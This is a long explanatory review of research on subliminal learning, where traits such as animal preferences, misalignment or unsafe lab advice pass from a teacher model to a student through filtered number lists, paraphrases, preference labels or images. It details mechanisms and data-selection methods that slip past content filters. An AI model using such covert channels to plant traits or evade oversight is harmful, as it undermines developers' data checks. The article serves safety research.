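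A more realistic version of the experiment used worked solutions to maths problems, which developers often collect from one model to train another. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's solutions still became misaligned, but students of the aligned teachers did not. The experiment with numbers is still the cleaner test, because a teacher can express an attitude much more easily in a page of reasoning, and a filter might miss it.

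Cloud and colleagues also looked for meaningful traces of the trait left in the data. They read many of the examples, used language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could infer the trait. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The data would therefore have passed the usual checks, though it may still have contained meaningful traces.

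Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A company could cause such an accident without designing a signal, by fine-tuning a model on data from another model that has the same base and an undetected flaw.

### Why a small step cannot lead away from the trait

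Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Scientific American compares a network to pushpins joined by strings. Pulling one string to match the teacher's network also moves other pins towards their positions in that network. The argument is easiest to follow with squared error, where the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

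Suppose the teacher was made by slightly changing the base model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small positive number. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output on the carrier inputs changes when each weight changes. Because ε is small, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the base model's by about εJΔ.

The student starts at θ₀. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate α, changes its weights by approximately

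α Jᵀ(εJΔ) = αε JᵀJΔ

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (αε JᵀJΔ) = αε ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times positive numbers, so it can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never against it. This holds whatever the carrier data are about, because the data enter only through J.

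Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small training step on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Δ is then the direction that reduces the loss on that sentence fastest. A small enough student step with a positive component along Δ will also reduce that loss. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore makes the student slightly better at predicting a sentence about owls.

### A model with two weights

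A simple example is a model that multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results, so that f(x) = θ · x. The base model's weights are (0, 0) and the teacher's are (0.2, 0.2). The carrier input is (1, 0), and (1, 1) represents a question about the trait.

On the carrier input, the teacher's output is 0.2 and the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves the student's weights by 0.5 × 0.2 × (1, 0), to (0.1, 0). The student has never trained on the trait question, but its answer rises from 0 to 0.1, a quarter of the way to the teacher's 0.4. More steps on the same carrier input would bring the weights to (0.2, 0) and the answer to 0.2, but no further, because this input contains no information about the second weight.

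Other questions turn out differently after the first step:

| Question | Base model | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the trait | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The student learns nothing about (0, 1), although the teacher's answer to it has changed. On (1, −1), the student's answer moves away from the teacher's, which still matches the base model's. The theorem allows this because its guarantee covers only the loss used to train the teacher. Here, that training moved the teacher's weights in the direction that raises the answer to (1, 1).

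Now suppose a student from another base model represents the trait question as (−1, 1). The same training step brings its weights to (0.1, 0), but its answer to that question falls to −0.1. The student has imitated the teacher's carrier output just as well while moving away from the trait. Real networks differ in far more complicated ways, but the example shows why a matching starting point matters.

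### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that the student never moves against the trait, so the student might not move at all. Even if the loss falls, the student's behaviour may not visibly change. A model could raise its probability of answering "owl" from 1% to 2% and still answer "dolphin" almost every time. In the online discussion, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that they would not have predicted their experimental results from the theorem alone. They argue that it is still informative because it rules out half of the possible outcomes, and because it wasn't obvious beforehand that the effect would depend on how the two models' weights are related.

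The proof also describes a simpler procedure than the one used in the language model experiments. It assumes that the teacher and student each take a single small step, whereas real training takes many steps and can leave the region where the approximation holds. The student in the proof matches the teacher's complete outputs, which for a language model means the probability of every possible next token. In the number experiments, the student is trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled, such as 574, and only in answers that passed the filter. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) regards transfer as expected when the student learns from full probabilities, but as much more puzzling when it learns from sampled tokens. This puzzle has led researchers to propose several competing explanations of what happens inside the network.

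The theorem also does not fully cover the owl case, because a teacher that only follows an instruction has the same weights as the base model, which would make the Δ in the proof zero. The theorem applies more directly to fine-tuned teachers, and Cloud and colleagues say that animal preferences transfer from those too.

### Learning digits from noise

To test the idea outside language models, Cloud and colleagues used a network that classifies handwritten digits. It had ten outputs, one for each digit, plus some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher. It learned to classify digits even though they trained it only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on pictures that contained no digits.

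Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times with three auxiliary outputs and pictures of random noise. The students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would score about 10%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which training pushed the student's weights with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps. They were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but a small push repeated over a whole training run can add up. When the researchers removed any part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students still matched the auxiliary outputs about as well as before.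 This is good evidence that the alignment described by the theorem caused the learning, at least in this small network.

The auxiliary outputs can teach the student about digits because both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through the algebra in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Matching the auxiliary outputs adjusts the shared layers, which also changes the digit outputs. More auxiliary outputs help because each gives more information about those layers. The researchers attribute the advantage of random noise over real pictures to the fact that noise exercises the whole network, while real pictures exercise only part of it.

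Li and colleagues conclude that shared starting weights are strictly necessary, but other digit experiments contradict them. According to a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, the *Nature* version adds transfer between digit networks with different starting weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, also find that closely matched starting weights are unnecessary. In their experiments, transfer depends on the teacher and student having compatible output heads, the final layers that produce the outputs. Shared starting weights are sufficient for the proof, but a looser match can be enough in practice.

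### How similar the two models must be

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, transmitted traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Transmission also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI developed from the same partly trained model. Cloud and colleagues say in the abstract of the *Nature* version that the effect occurs only when the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

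Tang and colleagues tested that restriction with small open models whose training histories are public. They fine-tuned teacher models to favour an animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
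|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

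Every row contains far more such students than chance would produce, so Tang and colleagues conclude that neither shared starting weights nor a shared design is necessary. But transfer between different models was usually very weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Those probabilities can include the probability of the word "bear", so this version is closer to Hinton's dark knowledge.

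These results weaken Cloud and colleagues' best argument that their filtering was adequate, which was that traits did not transfer between different base models. If numbers can carry a faint preference to an unrelated model, some of the signal may be common to many models. The steep drop from the first row of the table to the others still suggests that most of the signal is specific to the model.

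### The same meaning in other words

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used ordinary sentences instead of numbers as training data, and fixed their meaning in advance so that the teacher model could vary only the wording. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates, with or without an instruction to love a certain animal. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, along with any that contained words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each.

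They also tried sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table gives the rise in preference, in percentage points, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (within chance) | – |
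| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

A teacher model with a preference for dolphins might have softened the insults it paraphrased. Another model rechecked the paraphrases for this, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. They found seven softened or reversed insults about dolphins (0.3% of the accepted sample) and two about eagles. They also looked for words that could reveal the preference. The word "wave" appeared five times in this teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, but each use was justified by the original sentence. No people rated the paraphrases for faithfulness, so a consistent difference in tone remains possible.

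The result with insults is less surprising given that students of the neutral teacher, trained on the same insults, did not come to like dolphins any less. Training a model to reword a sentence evidently does little to make it adopt the sentence's opinion, so the insults did little to counteract the hidden preference. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that contrary content might block a trait when the training asks the model to express opinions.

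Even so, their experiment is closer to everyday practice, since developers do use models to reword training text. The results were also uneven. Owls, the best-known success with numbers, produced no reliable effect with paraphrases.

### Choosing between answers the student wrote

In all these experiments, the biased model produced the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instead used the biased model only to choose among another model's outputs. Developers often improve a model by training it to favour the answers that another model, the judge, prefers. Magistrali and colleagues had an unbiased copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. They told the judge, another copy of the same model, to love cats, lions or pandas.

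They did not ask the judge for an opinion. For each list c, they computed

score(c) = log p(c | loves cats) − log p(c | neutral)

where p is the probability that the judge would itself have written the list under each instruction. The list with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. They then trained the student with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. As a check, they trained another student with the two labels swapped.

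The student's preference score for lions rose by 9.5 points relative to a control when the judge favored lions, and fell by 3.7 when the "preferred" and "rejected" labels were swapped. For cats, the changes were +5.5 and −7.9. The reversal is convincing evidence that the labels caused the effect, because both students trained on the same lists. For pandas, the changes were only +0.3 and −1.1. Training on the preferred lists alone had smaller effects.

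Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel that carries one bit per comparison. Selecting a best and a worst list from five carries more, about 4.3 bits, because there are 20 possible choices. They also report that the effect can grow when the trained student writes new lists for a second round of judging. The effect grew for all three animals when they trained on preferred lists alone, but with DPO the gap between the normal and swapped students shrank for all three.

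The scoring rule also makes this experiment less like accidental transfer than the owl experiment. The rule selects lists that a cat-loving model would be more likely to write, and it requires access to the judge's probabilities, whereas a judge ordinarily just picks an answer. When the researchers had the judge pick between two lists, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. On all 50 test questions about cats, the student with normal labels gave cats a lower probability than the student with swapped labels. A judge that had acquired its bias by fine-tuning on numbers did better with lions and pandas but still failed with cats.

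## How the trait is carried

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues does not identify which numbers carry a trait or what changes inside the student. The rival explanations conflict less than their papers' titles suggest, because some describe where in the data the signal lies and others describe what the student learns from it.

### Numbers that rise with the owl

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) summarises an early explanation by Amir Zur and colleagues, called token entanglement. In its last step, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product u · h, where h is a list of numbers the network produces and u is a list stored for that token. The vocabulary has many more tokens than h has numbers, so the stored lists cannot all be independent, and changing h to favour one token also changes the scores of others.

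Suppose h has only two numbers, and the stored lists are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.3, 0.95) for "087" and (−0.2, 0.98) for "412". An instruction to love owls moves h by (1, 0). This raises the score of "owl" by 1 and the score of "087" by 0.3, and lowers the score of "412" by 0.2, so the teacher writes 087 slightly more often. A student that learns to write 087 more often might move its h by (0.3, 0.95), which raises the score of "owl" by 0.3 even though the word never appeared in training.

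Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Zur and colleagues found numbers that raise the scores of particular animals, and animals that raise the scores of particular numbers. But when Simon Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, the trait still transferred. Entanglement is also hard to apply to Qwen2.5, which splits numbers into single digits. Only ten digits could then carry the signal, far too few for each animal to have its own. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), adds that entanglement does not explain why a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favourite animal.

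### Where differently biased teachers would disagree

Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to what they call divergence tokens. At most points in a list, teacher models that prefer owls, cats or nothing in particular would write the same next token. At a few points, several tokens are almost equally likely, and the hidden preference determines which one the teacher writes. If an unbiased model gives the digit 4 a probability of 31% and the digit 7 a probability of 30%, a tiny shift toward 7 makes it the more likely choice. Each such choice reveals almost nothing about the preference, but a training set contains thousands of them.

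*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappeared when the lists were kept intact but these positions were excluded from the training loss, so that the student saw the digits without learning to predict them. The study also varied how randomly the teacher chose digits. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable digit, whereas a preference for eagles transferred better with more randomness. The study suggests that when one digit is much more probable than the rest, that digit is enough to reveal the teacher's preference, but when several digits are similarly probable, the teacher reveals its preference only if it sometimes writes each of them.

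This explanation shows where the signal is, but not why learning to write 7 instead of 4 should make a student model name owls.

### One direction in the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer reads a running total, which is a list of numbers, and adds its own contribution. Researchers can push the model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to this total. Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

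The teacher's vector is the average difference in the base model's activations, just before the answer, between number prompts with the cat instruction and number prompts with a neutral one. The student's vector comes from comparing its activations with the base model's on the same prompts. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for students of an unbiased teacher.

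Blank and colleagues then removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, and the resulting lists transmitted almost none of the preference. When they instead added the vector without the instruction, the lists transmitted the preference. In the trained student, they reset the activations along its learned direction to the base model's values, which removed over half of the effect and left the rest unexplained.

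Adding the vector to the base model made each token in the teacher's number lists about 4.6% more probable on average, roughly a third of the improvement from restoring the full instruction. Training a student to predict the lists therefore favors learning the vector, whatever its other effects.

The account also helps explain why preferences for some animals don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the base model never produced the preference, and none of the four preferences transferred. Across all 16 animals, steering strength and transfer strength had a correlation of 0.75. Peacocks looked like an exception because the vector steered the model well but the preference didn't transfer after two passes through the data, though it did after ten. Students also learned random vectors from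 teachers steered with them, but those vectors had no meaning.

Li and colleagues found another sign that the signal is simple. They trained students to match the internal activations of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, but only at a random subset of positions in the activation vector. Students that matched 500 or more positions, a fraction of the full width, named cats nearly as often as the teacher. The effect largely disappeared only when students matched a single position. A single direction spread across the whole vector would produce this result, since any large sample of its entries identifies it.

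### Teachers that follow an instruction and teachers that someone steers

Morgulis and Hewitt used a vector instead of an instruction. They trained it to make a model say a chosen phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans", and added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote number lists. Students trained on the lists became more likely to produce the phrase, though they still rarely said it. The method also transferred animal preferences in four models, only one of which had shown a clear effect with ordinary instructions. When they steered later layers of the teacher, the matching shift in the student also appeared in later layers. Subtracting the vector generally shifted the student the opposite way.

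These results show that numbers can carry a steering vector, but the evidence conflicts on whether they do so when the teacher is only following an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of steered and instructed teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers reproduced the vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of instructed teachers showed no such peak, although they acquired a comparable or stronger preference.

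Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the direction that represents a request for information about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues looked for the change that the cat instruction causes in number prompts, which may be a different direction. A second test by Hadley and Gultepe is harder to dismiss because it assumed no direction in advance. They froze the model and trained a single vector on the number lists. The vector transferred the preference better than LoRA did when the lists came from a steered teacher, but failed when they came from an instructed teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt report a similar failure from preliminary experiments.

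Blank and colleagues did find a vector that accounted for transfer in the same Llama model, using paraphrased text instead of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe's trained vector acted at only one layer, while LoRA can make a different change at each layer. An instruction's effect may therefore be too complicated for one vector at one layer but still have a large component along a single direction. The steering account is strong for steered teachers and for Qwen2.5-7B, but less secure as a general explanation.

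### Adding noise to both models

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between cats and numbers is meaningful or an accident of how the network stores information. If it is meaningful, a cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights before generating any data and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each weight matrix's own in Gemma and 15% in Llama, about the most they could add before the models stopped following instructions.

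Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. The conference abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives factors of 2.7 and 1.8, so the increase is more certain than its size. The experiment shows that accidental links can carry a preference, but not that they account for most of the transfer in an unaltered model. Noise might also simply make a model easier to change. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help distinguish these possibilities, but Hadley and Gultepe did not try it.

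*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes that superposition causes the accidental transfer of traits. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features share directions. In two small artificial models, suppressing superposition also suppressed transfer. In a language model, however, the biased numbers did not activate animal-related features more often than ordinary numbers did.

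### Emerald teachers and green students

Hadley and Gultepe conclude from their results that the link between traits and numbers is entirely arbitrary. If so, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions would have no reason to write similar lists. Experiments that Zhao and Zhong published in October 2026 count against this conclusion. They gave teachers 30 different traits of one kind, such as favourite colours, and measured how much each student's probability of naming each of the 30 had changed. Related traits rose together in all 30 experimental conditions, which covered five models and carriers such as numbers, chemical symbols and computer code.

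In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Emerald teachers, for example, could raise "green" more than "emerald". When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student became about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". These are ratios, so some of the answers may still be rare. A test for vermilion alone would have found almost nothing. The probabilities of all four red shades rose together in the first 50 steps of training, before red pulled ahead.

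Zhao and Zhong also checked which measurements predict this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measurement | Correlation with transfer in 12 settings |
|---|---|
| Effect of adding the teacher's vector to the student | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Similarity of the two traits' effects on the numbers or other carriers | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Information in the most entangled carriers | −0.13 to 0.44 |
| Effects on all carriers, weighted by entanglement | −0.04 to 0.29 |

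The steering account fits the results best, and token entanglement fits them worst. Entanglement fit better when each carrier was a single token, so the two-token numbers may have put it at a disadvantage. These results are all correlations, with no intervention to show which quantity causes transfer.

The clusters can be consistent with the noise result. Even if the mapping from preferences to numbers is arbitrary, similar preferences can change the numbers in similar ways. If preferences for crimson and scarlet shift the activations in nearly the same direction, an accidental but roughly linear link between activations and numbers will produce similar lists for both, though the lists will mean nothing to a reader.

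### Choosing examples instead of writing them

A biased teacher does not even have to write the data. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) with ordinary preference datasets, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives each pair a score, which *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* sets out as follows, with s standing for an instruction such as "You love owls":

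w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that the teacher assigns to an answer. If the teacher assigns both answers the same probability without the instruction, but makes r⁺ 1.5 times as likely as the other answer with it, w is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them with DPO, the method that Magistrali and colleagues used with a similar score. They don't add or rewrite any text, and the student never receives the instruction.

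The explanation rests on an approximation in which a model's log-probabilities split into two parts, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and answer:

log π(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

ψ and φ are lists of numbers. Write ψ₀ for the list with no instruction. The score then becomes

w ≈ [ψ(s) − ψ₀] · [φ(p, r⁺) − φ(p, r⁻)]

A high score means that the difference between the two answers points in the direction of the instruction's effect. Training the student to prefer r⁺ moves its ψ₀ in that direction, so the student starts to behave as if it had been given the instruction, even on unrelated prompts. The owl experiment fits the same formula because a teacher told to love owls tends to write lists that the instruction makes more likely. The teacher's sampling therefore takes the place of the selection.

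Aden-Ali and colleagues found that some selected datasets also affected students that differed from the scoring model. This would follow if different models represent the same answers in similar ways, which is more plausible for sentences than for random digits. The account's weakness is that the split is only approximate and is not guaranteed to hold well enough for a particular trait. The effect would also arise by accident only if a dataset's developers selected by this score or by something that happens to resemble it.

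*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. In this type of experiment, called phantom transfer, the teacher model answers everyday requests and a filter removes any answer that refers to the subject it favours. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in such filtered text, and that people and language models could often identify them by reading. Transfer between unrelated models may therefore depend partly on meaning that the filter missed.

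### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argued that the effect depends on the way researchers usually fine-tune the student. The study trained students of Qwen2.5-7B at many LoRA ranks, where a higher rank gives training more freedom to change the weights. The percentages below show how often students named the teacher's animal:

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Wolf |
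|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 50.4 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 37.1 |
| 256 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 22.0 |

Each animal preference transferred best at an intermediate LoRA rank, and none transferred under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The study also switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual words. Most of the effect remained when the changes were on only at the word "Qwen" in the introductory text, but very little remained when they were on everywhere except that word. Training and testing with "ChatGPT" in the introduction instead raised the wolf figure to 97.9% at rank 8 but eliminated the effect for cats. The results look fragile, as the study concludes, though they do not conflict with the steering account. Up to about rank 64, the main direction of the weight change alone reproduced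 most of the preference.

But the study used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Lawrence Feng replied in July that this had produced the hump. Morgulis and Hewitt summarise his reply as saying that the effect occurs at every rank once the learning rate and the amount of data suit that rank. Feng and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the question more fully in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They discarded any learning rate that made the student incoherent. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. A rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%.

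One proposed explanation is that LoRA strengthens transfer by restricting training, in which case other restrictions should too. Rank-256 students trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference. When large weight changes were penalized, they acquired it roughly as strongly as rank-8 students trained without the penalty, or more so. More data also helped, even under full fine-tuning, which needed orders of magnitude more lists than rank 2. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones. This fits the divergence-token explanation, since a repeated list contains no new positions where the teachers would disagree.

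Full fine-tuning can also transfer a trait with little data if the signal is strong. Morgulis and Hewitt transferred preferences this way with 10,000 lists from steered teachers. They also succeeded with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. Blank and colleagues attribute their failure to a few weights whose very large gradients overwhelm the small update along the teacher's vector. The Adam optimiser avoids this problem by scaling each weight's step separately. Morgulis and Hewitt needed an extensive search to find a suitable learning rate, so both results may be right for their settings.

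Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much these choices matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found almost no transfer in this model with 10,000 lists. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 and searched for good training settings, and their students trained on data from instructed teachers named the target animal almost every time. "Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, but LoRA does make the effect much easier to produce. A developer who uses it has more reason for concern than one who fine-tunes every weight on a modest dataset.

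The steering account also explains why the student needs many lists. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student as estimating a hidden vector from noisy evidence. An error that is barely noticeable in one training step can dominate the final estimate. Correcting for how strongly each direction affects the output brought the estimate much closer to the teacher's vector.

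### Other base models and other media

Several of these accounts can be true at once. The teacher's vector could show up in the data at the divergence tokens, and restricted training could favour the vector because a single direction is a simple way to fit those tokens. Accidental links in the weights would explain why the vector affects numbers. The log-linear formula describes a similar shift using probabilities rather than the network's internals. Token entanglement is the least plausible main cause, though it could contribute in models that represent entire numbers as single tokens.

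The accounts differ more in what they imply for a student with another base model and for data other than text. The entries below are inferences from each mechanism:

| Account | Student with another base model | Image or audio generators |
|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Works only if the same tokens happen to overlap | Possible if the model predicts codes, but not if it removes noise |
| Divergence tokens | No clear prediction, because the account omits how the student responds | Direct equivalent in models that predict codes |
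| Steering vector | Fails unless the vector affects the carrier data similarly in both models | Possible wherever one direction can produce the trait |
| Accidental links in the weights | Fails unless the two networks share them | Possible if teacher and student share a base |
| Log-linear selection | Works if both models represent the examples similarly | Choosing among existing items could be enough |

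Blank and colleagues tested the first column for number lists. When a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats taught a copy of itself, the student named the cat 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In students from four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Preferences did not pass between Qwen and OLMo either. Blank and colleagues' explanation is that some of a vector's effects carry meaning, which the filter removes, while others are specific to one model and remain in the numbers. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models, which suggests that this division is not exact.

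The steering account fails for the digit networks, the only case here without language. Blank and colleagues let the student change only the constants that each layer adds, which amounts to learning a steering vector, and the student did little better than guessing. An image or audio generator could likewise pass on a preference even if no single direction inside it accounts for the transfer.

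## Direct tests with images

Four experiments from the second half of 2026 come closest to testing whether generated pictures can pass on a trait. Of these, only the banana experiment trained an image generator on pictures made by another generator. The other three used models that read both pictures and text, and in two of those three, numbers carried the trait.

### A closer look at the bananas

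Wang and colleagues ran the banana experiment with Mechanist, a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about how models work, writes the code to test them and checks the results. The generator was Qwen-Image, an open latent diffusion model from Alibaba. To make the teacher, they paired pictures of bananas with neutral prompts that didn't contain the word "banana", such as "a fruit on a kitchen counter", and fine-tuned Qwen-Image on 112 of these pairs.

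They then wrote 600 prompts asking for a fruit, without saying which one, in various scenes and styles, and had the teacher generate pictures from them. Another AI model identified the main fruit in each picture, choosing from nine fruits and "other", and they threw out every picture it labeled a banana. The student trained on 164 of the remaining pictures. A control student trained on 164 pictures from a teacher without the banana training.

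Each student generated one image for each of 160 prompts such as "your favorite fruit". The banana teacher's student generated bananas in 25.6% of its images, or about 41 per run. The rate was 2.5% for the original Qwen-Image and 2.1% for the control student, or three to four images. These figures are averages over three training runs, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

A prompt asking an image generator for its favourite fruit tests which fruit it draws when none is specified. The training prompts were almost the same, and the training pictures showed apples and other fruit. The student therefore moved away from its own examples, which is more surprising than a student coming to prefer owls after training on number lists from a model that prefers them. However, number lists contain almost nothing a reader could recognise, while the 164 fruit pictures contain a lot of visible detail,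 some of which may have been related to bananas.

### What a viewer might have found

The filter checked only which fruit was the main object, so an image of a market stall with apples in front and bananas behind would count as "apple" and stay in the training set. Some prompts asked for "some fruit" or for fruit in a market stall, where a background of mixed fruit is quite likely. The filter therefore cannot guarantee that the set is free of bananas, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. The filter's accuracy is also unclear, because they name GPT-5.4 as the filtering model in the main text but GPT-4o, a much older model, in the appendix.

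Even a set with no bananas could contain visible hints. One of the prompts behind the teacher's own training pictures described a curved yellow banana on marble, in the style of a catalogue photo. If the teacher went on to draw yellowish apples on marble, the student could have learned that look, and Qwen-Image might tend to complete it with a banana. Such a hint may not be visible in any single picture. Tang and colleagues report that in some text models the frequencies of the numbers alone carry much of a teacher's preference. Similarly, a set of pictures could be slightly yellower on average, which a simple colour count would detect but a person looking through the pictures would not.

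The mix of fruit in the training pictures may matter too. The original Qwen-Image mostly draws apples, but only 50.3% of the student's training pictures showed them. The student may simply have learned to draw apples less often and everything else more often. In that case, oranges and pears should have become more common along with bananas. The classifier had already labelled every picture, so a full count of what the students drew would show whether this happened.

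A few changes to the experiment would distinguish a visible cause from a hidden signal specific to Qwen-Image. The predictions below are inferred from these two explanations.

| Change | If visible content carries the preference | If a hidden, model-specific signal does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pictures with a banana anywhere, and match the two training sets for fruit, colour and layout | The effect shrinks | The effect remains |
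| Have an unrelated generator redraw each picture, keeping its objects, colours and layout | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Train a student built on an unrelated generator | The effect remains | The effect mostly disappears |
| Train on the teacher's pictures of chairs or streets instead of fruit | The effect shrinks | Some effect may remain |

The unrelated student is probably the most informative of these, because teacher and student were both Qwen-Image. Tang and colleagues found with text that a faint preference can pass between unrelated models. Their results suggest that this test should have its own control, and that how much the effect shrinks matters more than whether it disappears. Repeating the experiment with teachers that favour pears or strawberries would also help. If each student came to favour its own teacher's fruit, a general drift away from apples could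 not explain the result.

The banana experiment shows that a filter for the main object does not stop a generator's preference from reaching a second generator. It isn't yet evidence of a signal that people cannot see, because no one has run the tests for one.

### Laboratory advice that passed as safe

Wang and colleagues' other experiment on hidden transfer used text for training and pictures only for testing. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 2,321 unsafe or wrong answers about laboratory work, then asked it for advice on routine matters such as disposing of needles or handling very cold liquids. They kept 2,380 of its answers that GPT-4o classified as safe and trained a student model on them. The student then answered 133 multiple-choice questions, each with a picture such as a hazard symbol. It chose an unsafe option 48.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and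 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. When shown a flammability warning, for example, the unsafe teacher's student recommended storing the chemical in a pressurised container.

This trait is more worrying than a preference for bananas, and a 30-point increase is large. However, the training answers were all about laboratory safety, and some of the "safe" ones were not very good. One advised keeping used needles in containers until a healthcare provider confirmed the collection instructions, but didn't mention that the containers should be puncture-proof. If many answers were this vague, the student could have learned carelessness from their content. It might also have become worse at this kind of question in general, because half-wrong advice is poor training material. Comparison with the control student rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause, but not poorer text.

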